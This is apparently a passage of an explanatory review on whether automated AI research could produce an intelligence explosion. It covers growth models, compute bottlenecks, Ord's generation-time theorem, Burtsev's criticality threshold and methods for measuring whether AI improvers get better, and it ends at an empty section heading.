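The ratio λ/β is easier to estimate than λ or β separately, because under steady growth it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that pretraining efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples, since staff numbers and computing for experiments have both grown at about that rate. These figures give a ratio of exactly 1, which is the boundary between acceleration and slowdown.

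Other published figures give both lower and higher ratios. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year for the largest models, which would make the ratio about 0.83. An estimate for the whole development process, including post-training, is tenfold a year, which would make it about 2.1. The growth rate of research effort is also uncertain. Estimates of staff growth range from twofold to threefold a year, but they count all employees, and nobody outside the companies knows how much compute goes to AI agents that do research.

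Eth and Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), concluded from the historical evidence that feedback could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research and so supplies the labor. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work, along with a 2024 study by Erdil and others, as evidence that software progress would not accelerate if research effort stayed fixed.

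The research organization Epoch AI published estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, report that the ranges fall on both sides of 1. Much of the probability lies above 1, so they think a software-driven explosion is hard to rule out. But they also call the measures of research inputs and outputs very imperfect. Researchers don't observe algorithmic progress directly, and usually infer it from the part of a model's improvement that extra compute does not explain. An error in estimating the contribution of compute therefore becomes an error in the estimate for algorithms.

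Even a precise historical estimate of λ might not apply to AI researchers, because it would be based on people, who differ in their training and interests. A million copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more. The futurist Ramez Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will raise AI capabilities dramatically. However, AI researchers can also work faster, which does not cause duplication in the same way. One researcher working ten times as fast can learn from each result before starting the next experiment, which ten researchers working in parallel can't do. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, reports Patel's estimate that current AI works about ten times as fast as people.

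β could also change. Some improvements have low ceilings. For example, if a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical capacity, better code can at most double its speed. Filtering pretraining data may also be a one-time gain, whereas Cunningham and colleagues think that AI systems could keep helping to design new reinforcement learning environments. If AI mostly speeds up work that is close to a ceiling, progress could accelerate for a while and then slow down, a pattern they call a growth spurt.

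The capabilities that help AI research may differ from those that are useful in the wider economy. AI might become much better at optimizing algorithms, and so speed up its own development, while improving slowly at work where results are hard to check. The feedback could then be strong but have little effect on the economy, and someone who measures AI progress by its economic effect could miss it entirely.

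### Whether scarce compute blocks the feedback

The growth model above treats labor as the only input to research, but AI researchers also need compute to train models and test their ideas. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to the final training runs of its models, and the rest went to experiments and other development work. Adding more AI researchers might therefore just make them wait longer for chips.

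How much this matters depends on whether labor can substitute for experiments. Suppose research effort is $L^{\alpha}E^{1-\alpha}$, where E is the compute for experiments and α is the weight of labor. If E stays fixed, more AI labor raises effort by less than before, and the exponent in the growth equation becomes

$$r = 1 + \alpha\lambda - \beta$$

In the favorable case above, λ was 0.6 and β was 0.5. If labor and experiments have equal weight, r falls from 1.1 to 0.8, and progress slows instead of accelerating. To keep r above 1, labor would need a weight of more than 0.83. It may also be harder to substitute labor for experiments than this formula assumes. If every idea requires a fixed amount of experimental compute, then once all the chips are in use, additional AI researchers contribute nothing.

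The main counterargument is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If doubling efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many useful experiments, the number of experiments grows along with the number of AI researchers, and r goes back to 1.1. AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment by choosing it better, stopping it early or testing an idea on a small model first.

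Small experiments are useful only if their results carry over to large models. Gundlach and others estimated that pretraining became 1.5 times as efficient each year at small scale, but 2.5 times as efficient at the scale of the largest models. So some of the most valuable improvements may hardly show up in small experiments. If researchers have to test ideas at close to full size, and full-size models keep growing, they may use efficiency gains to run larger experiments rather than more experiments.

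Compute may also limit how useful a discovery is after researchers have made it. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which T is the compute used for training:

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

With T = 100, improving the algorithms from A = 50 to A = 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further, even to 1,000, has no effect until the company gets more training compute. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp limit, but the example shows how automated research could produce many good ideas and still improve the next model only slightly.

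The available data do not settle the dispute. In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how well labor substitutes for experimental compute from how AI companies responded to changes in the relative prices of the two, but the findings were inconclusive. Ho and Whitfill therefore call for experiments. A company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labor and compute and compare their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor to make such a trial cheaper. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

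In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors write that they do not find the evidence for any of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. It is also reasonable to treat compute as fixed only over short periods, because the world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year and AI companies can use their revenue to buy more. This creates another feedback loop, in which better AI earns more money, which pays for more chips, which make AI better. This loop is slower than the one through software because someone has to build the chips and data centers. It also depends on politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

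### When a small gain grows and when it fades

Mikhail Burtsev, in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, does not assume that AI does all the research. Burtsev's question is what happens to a small lead. Suppose a company's AI becomes slightly more capable than it would otherwise have been at that time. The lead speeds up later research, but it also brings the company sooner to problems that are harder to solve. Whether the lead grows or fades depends on

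$$\mathcal{R}_{AI} = \frac{\chi a}{\sigma}$$

The strength of the feedback, a, is how much a given gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later AI research. The share of this effect that survives the development process is χ, and the rate at which further progress gets harder is σ. Together they give a number that resembles the reproduction number of a disease, which is the average number of people each patient infects. When this number is above 1, a small lead grows from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below 1, the lead fades.

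Suppose the feedback strength is 3 and the hardening rate is 2. If half of the effect survives, the result is 0.5 × 3/2 = 0.75, and the lead fades. If 80% survives, the result is 0.8 × 3/2 = 1.2, and the lead grows. The surviving share might rise because the company found a faster way to check and adopt its AI's suggestions, even if the AI became no more intelligent.

The growth model is a special case. If x is the logarithm of A, then dA/dt = kA^r becomes

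$$\frac{dx}{dt} = k\,e^{(\lambda-\beta)x}$$

Burtsev's number is the feedback that reaches later research (λ) divided by the hardening rate (β). The values 1.2 and 0.75 match those in the two cases with λ = 0.6. Burtsev's version adds that these quantities can change as AI improves, that gains take time to have an effect, and that improvements can spread between organizations.

The speed of research does not appear in the formula. If a company doubles its research speed by spending more, it both gets the benefits of a small lead and reaches the harder problems twice as fast. Progress can therefore be fast or slow whether $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ is above or below 1, so the slope of a benchmark chart can't show which is the case.

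#### Delay

A gain speeds up later research only after it has become part of a working successor. With $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ = 1.2, a hardening rate of 2 and a delay of half a year, a small lead would take about 44 years to double at the baseline research speed in Burtsev's scenarios. Faster research shortens this time, but the lead's growth rate can never exceed $\ln(\mathcal{R}_{AI})$ divided by the delay, which is about 36% a year in this example. Even with unlimited research speed, the lead would take 1.9 years to double. A company could therefore cross the threshold long before anyone could distinguish the effect from ordinary progress.

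#### Finite room for progress

The calculation with a surviving share of 0.8 kept the hardening rate at 2, but in Burtsev's main scenarios the rate rises as AI improves. It equals 2/(1 − x), where x is AI capability, running from 0 today to 1 at the limit of the current research approach. The surviving share starts at one half and rises toward 1. With a feedback strength of 3, $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ starts at 0.75, passes 1 when x is about 0.11, peaks at only 1.06, and falls below 1 again when x is about 0.30. Small gains therefore grow only between those two values of x, and this period ends well before AI reaches the limit.

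Burtsev sets the level for artificial general intelligence, or AGI, at 0.5 and the level for superintelligence at 0.8. Without feedback, AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure chosen to agree broadly with surveys of experts. The delay is half a year in every scenario with feedback:

| Feedback strength | Peak of $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
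| 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Nobody has measured the feedback strength, the surviving share or the hardening rate, so these are not forecasts. But they show that feedback can matter without crossing the threshold. A strength of 0.5 never comes close to it but brings superintelligence forward by almost 22 years. Feedback also has a much larger effect on the time between AGI and superintelligence than on the time until AGI, so two people could roughly agree about when AGI will arrive and still disagree widely about how soon superintelligence will follow.

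The limit applies to one research approach. A new architecture or training method could extend it, which would lower the hardening rate and might raise $\mathcal{R}_{AI}$ above 1 again. Progress could then come in several bursts, each ending when researchers have exhausted the current approach.

Burtsev treats a shortage of hardware differently from a shortage of ideas. In one set of calculations, software improves as before, but a company can use a more capable system only when it has enough chips and power to run it. If infrastructure can support eight times the compute needed for AGI when the software is ready, the constraint makes no difference. At twice the required compute, it delays superintelligence but not AGI, and at three-quarters, it delays both. In these calculations, the shortage limits which systems people can use but doesn't change the strength of the feedback. The earlier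 argument about experiments suggests that a real shortage could also affect the feedback.

#### Several laboratories

Improvements also spread between companies through publications, shared software and people who change jobs. Suppose that in each of two companies, a gain of 1 leads to a gain of 0.7 in the next cycle at the same company and 0.4 at the other. Alone, each company's gains would shrink every cycle, because 0.7 is less than 1. But if both start with a gain of 1, each gains 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1 in the next cycle, which is above the threshold of 1, so their gains grow.

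For more companies, Burtsev arranges these numbers in a matrix and calculates its largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which gains eventually multiply across the whole network. Burtsev then compares three invented networks. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leading laboratory starts exactly at the threshold. This network reaches AGI after 10.4 years and superintelligence 6.1 years later. In the second, open laboratories put in 20% less research effort, and each is below the threshold, but they share a lot. This network reaches AGI slightly sooner, after 9.8 years, and superintelligence only 2.8 years later. The third network, of competing blocs that put in 20% more effort but share less than the open laboratories, reaches AGI first, after 9.0 years, and superintelligence 4.5 years later. Estimates for a single company could therefore miss feedback that passes through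 its competitors.

### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026) argues that the feedback would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". Naam agrees that AI already helps to improve AI and expects very rapid progress compared with almost any other technology. The dispute is about whether even fully autonomous self-improvement would turn that progress into an explosion.

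Naam's chart of the strength of the loop links to a model paper from the Elasticity Institute. This is almost certainly *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, since all of Cunningham and colleagues belong to that institute. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three quantities:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of capability on effort} \times \text{effect of efficiency on capability} > 1$$

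The return to research is the ratio λ/β, which they put at 1. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Past data suggest that doubling effective compute, through more chips or better algorithms, adds about 4.5 points. With a return of 1, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort for the loop to sustain itself, which is roughly a 15% increase per point. For example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the new model had made its research 15% more productive.

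Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. The two models' scores differ by 16 points, and Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity, which comes to about 9% per point. This figure is very likely too high, but it is still below the 15% needed for the loop to sustain itself, so they conclude that the loop was not yet doing so.

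On these figures, the loop would need to be a little less than twice as strong, rather than 5 to 10 times. The difference could come from the weight given to labor. Cunningham and colleagues note that a gain in staff productivity raises research output by a smaller proportion, because research also needs compute. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If labor has a weight of one third, a fourfold productivity gain multiplies research effort by only $4^{1/3}$, or about 1.6, and the loop is about five times too weak. If the true gain is twofold, effort rises by a factor of 1.26, and the loop is about eleven times too weak. Naam's range is therefore plausible under the paper's assumptions, if one treats compute as a separate input and allows for some exaggeration by the staff.

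A different calculation in the paper also suggests a large gap. Cunningham and colleagues interpret a 2023 study as implying that one ECI point is worth about as much as 15–30% more AI researchers of the same quality. If companies spend their money efficiently, the effect on total research effort is this percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget that pays for running AI researchers. To reach 15%, that share would have to be between half and all of the budget. The actual share is not public. Cunningham and colleagues think it was still low in 2026, but it has been growing fast. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

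The main weakness of these calculations is that they use averages for something that is changing. Suppose all of a fourfold gain had come with the last 8 of the 16 points, because earlier models were too unreliable to help much. Each of those points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold, at least before any allowance for compute. The threshold also depends on how fast the efficiency of AI software grows. If it grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate, instead of threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7% per point, so the original 9% would be enough. The note for METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

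Several of Naam's other arguments do not depend on this calculation. One is that keeping up the pace of AI progress takes exponentially more resources. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found something similar in data on research spending. According to Smith's summary, AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. Garicano and Imas also concluded from an economic model that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

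This is evidence that β is above 0, but an explosion is possible even then. With λ = 0.6, keeping the growth rate steady takes about 1.8 times as much research effort for every doubling of efficiency if β = 0.5, and about 2.5 times as much if β = 0.8. In both cases an observer would see the required effort rise exponentially. But if AI does the research, a doubling of efficiency also doubles the amount of labor that the same chips provide, which is more than enough when β = 0.5 but too little when β = 0.8. So the rising effort counts against an explosion only if it more than doubles each time, or if the extra effort requires something that AI can't supply, such as chips.

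Naam also argued that AI progress showed no sign of runaway acceleration. In its November study of Anthropic, METR tentatively attributed most of a recent speed-up to AI. That finding weakens this argument but does not refute Naam's estimate, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up progress. If outside inputs kept growing at a steady pace, then under Cunningham and colleagues' condition, a loop with half the strength needed to sustain itself would double the long-run rate of progress, and a loop with a fifth of the needed strength would raise it by a quarter.

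Patel's comparison of AI research with mathematics is mainly an argument about what AI will soon be able to do. In mathematics, models went from poor to better than the best people within a few years. If that happens in AI research, an average over the past two years will be a poor predictor of the next two. Naam also acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that a breakthrough could change the outlook. But an AI as good as the best researchers would still need chips for its experiments and would face any increase in difficulty that comes with progress.

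## How the time each cycle takes limits the speed of growth

In the growth model, better software speeds up research as soon as someone discovers it, but in practice a discovery helps only after developers have built it into a working system. Ord calls the time between an improvement and the next one it helps produce the *generation time*. Unless this time shrinks toward zero, ability cannot become infinite by any date, however large each gain is.

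### How a smooth equation reaches infinity

The growth model has the form dA/dt = f(A), where f(A) is the rate of improvement at ability A. Suppose that f(A) is A² per year and ability starts at 1. Ability takes half a year to rise from 1 to 2, a quarter of a year to rise from 2 to 4, and an eighth to rise from 4 to 8. These times add up to one year, so the model fits infinitely many doublings into the first year. In general, a small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A), and the time needed to pass every finite level is

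$$t^* = \int_{A_0}^{\infty} \frac{dA}{f(A)}$$

The model has a singularity when this integral is finite. Moravec (2003) solved the equation for exponents just above 1 in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*. If f(A) is $A^{1+1/n}$ and ability starts at 1, the singularity comes at time n, which is year 10 for an exponent of 1.1 and year 100 for an exponent of 1.01.

Growth can also be super-exponential, eventually overtaking every exponential, without reaching a singularity. Ord's example is f(A) = A ln A. From a starting level of 2, ability reaches 6.6 after one year, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three, but it is finite at every date. This equation could describe a population of A researchers who each become slightly more productive as the population grows. Ord notes that the inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred it because he found it hard to see how a finite world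 could produce infinite knowledge. Among smooth equations this is a narrow middle case, since a power of A even slightly above 1 produces a singularity.

### Why a process with fixed cycles cannot

Now suppose that each system needs a full year to produce its successor, and that the gain is again A²:

$$A_{n+1} = A_n + A_n^2$$

In the stepwise version, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is extremely fast, but the smooth version is already infinite after one year, when the stepwise version has only reached 2. The smooth version grows faster because every tiny gain starts producing further gains at once, while a successor in the stepwise version contributes nothing until it exists.

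A larger gain per cycle would not change this. Ability could become infinite by a certain date only if there were infinitely many cycles before that date or if a single cycle produced an infinite gain. Five years has room for only five year-long cycles, and five finite gains have a finite sum. The same holds if cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

Doubling times can hide this limit. In the sequence above, ability takes on average 12 months to double in the first cycle, 7.6 months in the second, then 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1. Each cycle still takes a year, but an observer who extrapolated the doubling times to zero might expect a singularity. Ord therefore recommends tracking the generation time separately from the doubling time.

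### Ord's theorem

Let $T_n$ be the length of the nth cycle and $\Delta A_n$ the finite gain it brings. Ord's theorem states that

$$A(t) \text{ has a singularity} \iff \sum_n T_n < \infty \ \text{ and } \ \sum_n \Delta A_n = +\infty$$

If the cycle times have an infinite sum, only finitely many cycles can finish by any given date, so ability is finite at that date. If the gains have a finite sum, ability can never exceed its starting level plus that sum. A singularity therefore requires cycle times with a finite sum and gains with an infinite sum. These conditions are also sufficient. If both hold, every cycle finishes before some fixed date, and for any level of ability, some cycle takes ability past it. Ability therefore passes every level by that date, which is what a singularity means.

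A singularity, in which ability becomes infinite in a finite time, requires the cycle times to have a finite sum and the gains to have an infinite sum. Even enormous gains can't make up for cycle times that fail this condition. Suppose the cycles last 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and each one multiplies ability by $2^A$. There is no singularity, because the cycle times have an infinite sum. Now suppose the cycles shorten slightly faster, with the nth lasting $1/n^{1.01}$ years, and each adds only 1/n to ability. The gains still have an infinite sum, but the cycle times add up to about 100.6 years, so ability becomes infinite after that time.

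### Solomonoff's example

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), the early AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described a process whose cycles do shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. AI systems take over the research that keeps making computers faster, and they run on the computers they improve. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AI systems then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on. The doublings take 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years in total, so the model has a singularity at year 4, when computer speed becomes infinite. Solomonoff expected self-improving AI between 1991 and 2045.

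Suppose, however, that no cycle can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first four doublings go ahead as before, and the fourth takes exactly three months. Every later doubling also takes three months:

| Time | Speed with no minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Year 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Year 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Year 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
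| Year 3.75 | 16 | 16 |
| Year 4 | infinite | 32 |
| Year 5 | – | 512 |
| Year 6 | – | 8,192 |

Speed now grows sixteenfold every year, which is ordinary exponential growth. The two versions are identical for the first 3.75 years.

A more realistic process would include some waiting that does not speed up along with the work. If 21 of the first 24 months are thinking time, which halves with each doubling, and the other 3 are a fixed wait, successive doublings take 24, 13.5, 8.3, 5.6 and 4.3 months, and approach 3 months without reaching it. The fixed wait limits the speedup in the same way as the unautomated tasks in Amdahl's law.

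The theorem is not very reassuring by itself, because a minimum can be very short. With a minimum of one day, Solomonoff's process would be about a thousand times its original speed just before year 4, and would then double every day. It would never reach a singularity, but a month later it would be about a billion times faster still. Real computers would run into physical limits long before that. Ord also points out that faster chips have required growing amounts of labor and capital, which the example ignores. In practice, growth depends on how short the cycles can get and how much each one achieves. In an interview with Wiblin, recorded in July 2026, Ord thought that recursive self-improvement would probably not set off an intelligence explosion. The theorem alone does not support that conclusion, since it only rules out infinite ability.

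### How long cycles take

Ord gives rough ranges for how long different loops take. A successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips might take decades to develop, better pretraining takes months, and an agent can revise its own harness in seconds. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* likewise gives the software loop the shortest delays and the chip production loop, which requires new factories, the longest.

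Shorter cycles speed up growth only if they still produce enough improvement. An agent that keeps rewriting its harness will probably run out of useful changes if the model inside stays the same. Further progress then has to wait for a new model, so the fastest loop does not determine the pace of the whole process.

Training could become faster. Eth and Davidson, in their earlier work for Forethought, considered whether training time would become a bottleneck. If a training run took three months and each generation made the next run 10% shorter, infinitely many runs would fit into 30 months. But after 66 generations, a run would take about two hours. Shortening runs further would require still more efficient training, and developers would also need time to test each result. Ord expects the length of training runs to reach a minimum, and says that Eth and Davidson do not claim it could keep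 shrinking forever.

Measured figures for whole cycles are hard to find. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* assumes a half-year delay as a plausible length for a cycle. Release dates are a poor substitute for measurements because a company can work on several models at once, and a new release may share its pretraining with the last one. Anthropic, for example, released new models in September and November 2026, but the gap between them isn't necessarily the length of a cycle. To measure the generation time, a company would have to record when an improvement first helped its researchers and when the next improvement that depended on it first helped them.

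### Larger gains in cycles of fixed length

Growth settles into an exponential in the three-month example because each cycle brings one doubling. If the gains themselves get larger, growth can remain super-exponential even with a fixed delay. This happens in the closest thing to a reply to Ord, a mathematical study by Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They start from the same growth model but assume that an improvement helps with research only after a delay, D:

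$$\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A(t)^{1-\beta}\,\bigl(kA(t-D)\bigr)^{\lambda}$$

Here c and k are constants, and λ and β have the same roles as before. Research labor at any moment depends on the software that existed a time D earlier. Over the next period of length D, labor therefore depends only on software that already exists, so progress in that period is finite. The same is true of each later period, so there is no singularity, whatever the returns to research.

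Li and colleagues use a ratio λ/β of about 1.39, taken from a working paper by Chan and others. If efficiency at first grows at a rate that would double it every 4.5 months, then with no delay it becomes infinite in the smooth model in under 17 months. With a three-month delay, efficiency never becomes infinite, but its logarithm eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Once growth follows this pattern, software that has become 10 times as efficient is 100 times as efficient about six months later, and 10,000 times about six months after that.

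Li and colleagues agree with Ord about the singularity, but they also show how explosive growth can be without one. Their result requires all the AI labor in the model to pass through the delay, and they do not extend it to systems that also have an instant loop. An agent that rewrites its harness comes close to having such a loop, but even its changes take some time.

### Four outcomes and what they require

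A *constant multiple* means that AI speeds up research by a fixed factor. If the factor is ten, the company reaches in one year the level it would otherwise have reached in ten. The curve of progress keeps its shape, so progress that would have leveled off still levels off, only sooner. In *exponential growth*, ability increases by the same percentage in every equal period. In *super-exponential growth*, that percentage rises without limit. A *singularity* requires ability to pass every finite level by a particular date.

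These outcomes place different demands on the three premises:

| Outcome | Closure | Stability | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant multiple | People can keep some tasks | AI tools stay as useful as before | Progress would have continued without AI |
| Exponential growth from feedback | People can keep tasks whose length does not grow | Successors keep their research ability | Each cycle brings at least the same percentage gain |
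| Super-exponential growth | People can keep tasks of fixed length only if percentage gains grow without limit | Successors keep their research ability | Percentage gains grow, or cycles keep shortening |
| Singularity | Every step must become faster without limit | Research ability must last through infinitely many transitions | Gains can shrink if their sum is infinite |

Closure matters most for a singularity. If a person has to spend one hour on every cycle, the cycles can't be shorter than an hour, so the theorem rules out a singularity. Removing that person isn't enough, because training, experiments and manufacturing would also have to become arbitrarily fast. A singularity can result from smaller gains per cycle than exponential growth requires. Adding a fixed amount in every cycle is enough if the cycles shorten fast enough, but produces only linear growth if the cycle length is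 fixed.

Several of these patterns could follow one another. Ord describes a process that starts at the exponential rate of human research and accelerates as AI shortens the cycles. Suppose each cycle improves ability by 10%. Ability grows by 10% a year if a cycle takes a year, but more than triples each year if a cycle takes a month. While the cycles are getting shorter, the growth rate rises and the curve looks super-exponential. Once they stop getting shorter, growth is exponential again at the higher rate, and it flattens when ability approaches a ceiling. The type of chip, the type of algorithm or the available training data might set that ceiling well below the limits of intelligence itself.

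The dangers that people associate with an intelligence explosion do not depend on a singularity. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* describes an explosion as years of progress compressed into months or less. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would fit five years of progress into six months. Ord warns that such a speed-up could be dangerous because society would have much less time to respond to each advance.

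### How the measure of ability changes the picture

Whether growth counts as exponential depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess ratings use the Elo scale, on which a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Similarly, if A grows at the rate f(A) = A ln A, then A grows super-exponentially but its logarithm grows only exponentially.

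A singularity survives this change of scale, because if A passes every finite level by some date, so does its logarithm. But it may not survive a change to a measure that has a maximum. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. Suppose an AI system completes 90% of its tasks correctly, and this share rises by one percentage point a month. It fails on one task in 10 at the start, one in 20 after five months and one in 100 after nine. After ten months it never fails, so the average number of tasks per failure is infinite. This average is 100/(10 − t) after t months. Its graph has the same shape as a singularity in the growth model, even though reliability has only risen steadily from 90% to 100%.

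The theorem does not rule this out, even if the system improves in monthly cycles, because the theorem assumes that every gain is finite. On the scale of tasks per failure, the step from 99% to 100% is an infinite gain. Ord compares this infinity with one in an early mathematical description of a black hole's event horizon, which disappeared when physicists changed coordinates.

METR's time horizon is a popular measure based on the length of tasks that AI can complete. Ord considers it somewhat like a failure time. A system that did every kind of task in the test perfectly could have an infinite time horizon and still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples. Even unlimited computational efficiency might leave gaps in AI's abilities, particularly in fields where nobody can reliably judge the results. A singularity on one measure could therefore mean only that AI had mastered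 what that measure covers.

### Why a limited record cannot settle the long-run shape

Both conditions in the theorem concern infinite sums, which cannot be determined from a record of finitely many cycles. If the nth cycle lasts 1/n years in one process and $1/n^{1.01}$ years in another, the first thousand cycles take 7.5 years in the first process and 7.3 in the second. Small measurement errors could hide that difference, but if the gains are the same in both processes and have an infinite sum, only the second process has a singularity.

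Accelerating growth does not settle the question either. Suppose ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%, and so on. Ability rises about 310-fold in the first year and the growth rate never stops rising, but ability is finite at every date. An economist who fitted the standard growth model to the first few months would still predict a singularity, because in that model any super-exponential growth leads to one, whatever the data.

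A famous forecast failed in this way. Li and colleagues recount that in 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a curve to two thousand years of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. But population growth began to slow within about a decade of the forecast.

Observers can do better if they know which alternatives to compare. Li and colleagues imagine an observer who sees every improvement and has to decide whether they arrive at a steady rate or at a rate that rises by a known factor each time. Under their approximate formula, the observer needs about 130 improvements for an error rate of 5% if each one raises efficiency by 1%, and about 61% of the expected time before the singularity then remains. If each improvement doubles efficiency, the observer needs far fewer, but after nine of them only about 9% of the expected time is left. An explosion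 made of many small steps would therefore be easier to notice early than one made of a few large steps.

Real observers don't see every improvement or know the rates in advance. Li and colleagues show that if observers know only that the rate might be rising by some unspecified amount, no fixed number of observations is enough to tell whether it is, because the rise could always be too small to detect. Small uncertainties also greatly affect the date. Using an illustrative range for the returns to research, Li and colleagues calculate a median wait of 17 months in the cases where the smooth model has a singularity, but in 15% of those cases the wait is longer than five years.

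Ord still treats evidence of increasing returns as a reason to take an explosion more seriously, and evidence of decreasing returns as a reason to doubt it. Ord also suggests looking at how returns change over time and how far developers could shorten each cycle. Engineers may be able to judge from how a training run works whether it will ever take less than a day, which a growth curve can't show. Ord therefore proposes that governments might require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

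## Measurements of whether improved systems improve faster

A growth curve can show that AI is progressing faster without showing why. To find out whether improvements speed up further improvement, researchers need to compare an improver, the part that produces the changes, with the one it replaced. Few experiments have done this. The most discussed measurement of 2026, METR's study of Anthropic, instead concerns the pace of a whole company.

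### A better answer, a better system and a better improver

In September 2026 OpenAI reported that about 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The agents proved that a solution can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) reports that they used about 130 billion output tokens (words or pieces of words). This result doesn't show that the same agents would solve the next problem with less work.

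A better system performs better on later tasks, after it has started afresh. A better improver gets more improvement out of the same resources. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a survey of robot learning, separate the two with a pair of equations:

$$x_{t+1} = U_{\varphi_t}(x_t, D_t), \qquad \varphi_{t+1} = R(\varphi_t, x_t, D_t)$$

Here x is the learner, φ is the improver and D is the experience gathered in round t. In the first equation, the improver uses the experience to update the learner. In the second, a revision process R uses the same experience to change the improver.

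Suppose a robot keeps dropping a cup. Han and colleagues define four levels of evidence, which would apply to the robot as follows:

| Level | What the evidence shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The system adapts during one attempt | The robot feels the cup slip and tightens its grip, but after a reset it drops the next cup |
| L1 | The system keeps an ability | After training on its failures, the robot drops fewer cups in later attempts |
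| L2 | The system revises its learning process and uses the revision | The robot's software notices that its data contain few slips, and from then on it collects more of them |
| L3 | The revised process works better | Robots trained with the new way of collecting data improve more than identical robots trained with the old way |

Many claims of recursive self-improvement rest on evidence at L2. A system that rewrites its own training code has changed its improver, but the new code may be no better than the old. The levels also don't measure autonomy. A system that needs a lot of human help could reach L3 while one that runs entirely by itself stays at L1.

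Whether changing part of a system changes the improver depends on how the system uses that part. A robot can use a model of the physical world to plan its next movement, which makes the model part of the learner, or to generate practice data, which makes it part of the improver. Adjusting numbers under an unchanged learning rule does not revise the improver, because the system is only carrying out the rule.

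### The same starting point and the same budget

Suppose an old improver raised a system's score from 50 to 60, and a new improver then raised it from 60 to 75. The larger gain may mean that the new improver is better, or that the system learned more easily because it was already more capable. If the new improver had raised the score only from 60 to 65, the smaller gain could mean that it was worse or that the remaining problems were harder. To distinguish these explanations, an experiment can give each improver a copy of the system that scored 50 and the same resources.

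Han and colleagues require both copies of the learner to start with the same policy (the program that chooses its actions) and the same memory. Each improver uses its own update code and anything it has learned about making improvements. If researchers give both improvers the same recorded experience, the test shows which one makes better use of it. If each improver gathers its own experience, the test also measures how well it chooses what to try.

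The budget matters because an improver can seem more skilled just by trying more changes. If each proposed change has a 5% chance of working, an improver that tries 10 changes has a 40% chance of finding at least one that works, and an improver that tries 50 has a 92% chance, even though its proposals are no better.

The final test also has to be separate from the tests that guided the improvements. Suppose a system has produced 80 versions of itself, each with a 50% chance of solving any problem. On a test of 200 problems, the highest-scoring version would get about 58% or 59% by luck, and a researcher who reported that score would be reporting an improvement of 8 or 9 points that hadn't happened.

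### When the next improvement takes less work

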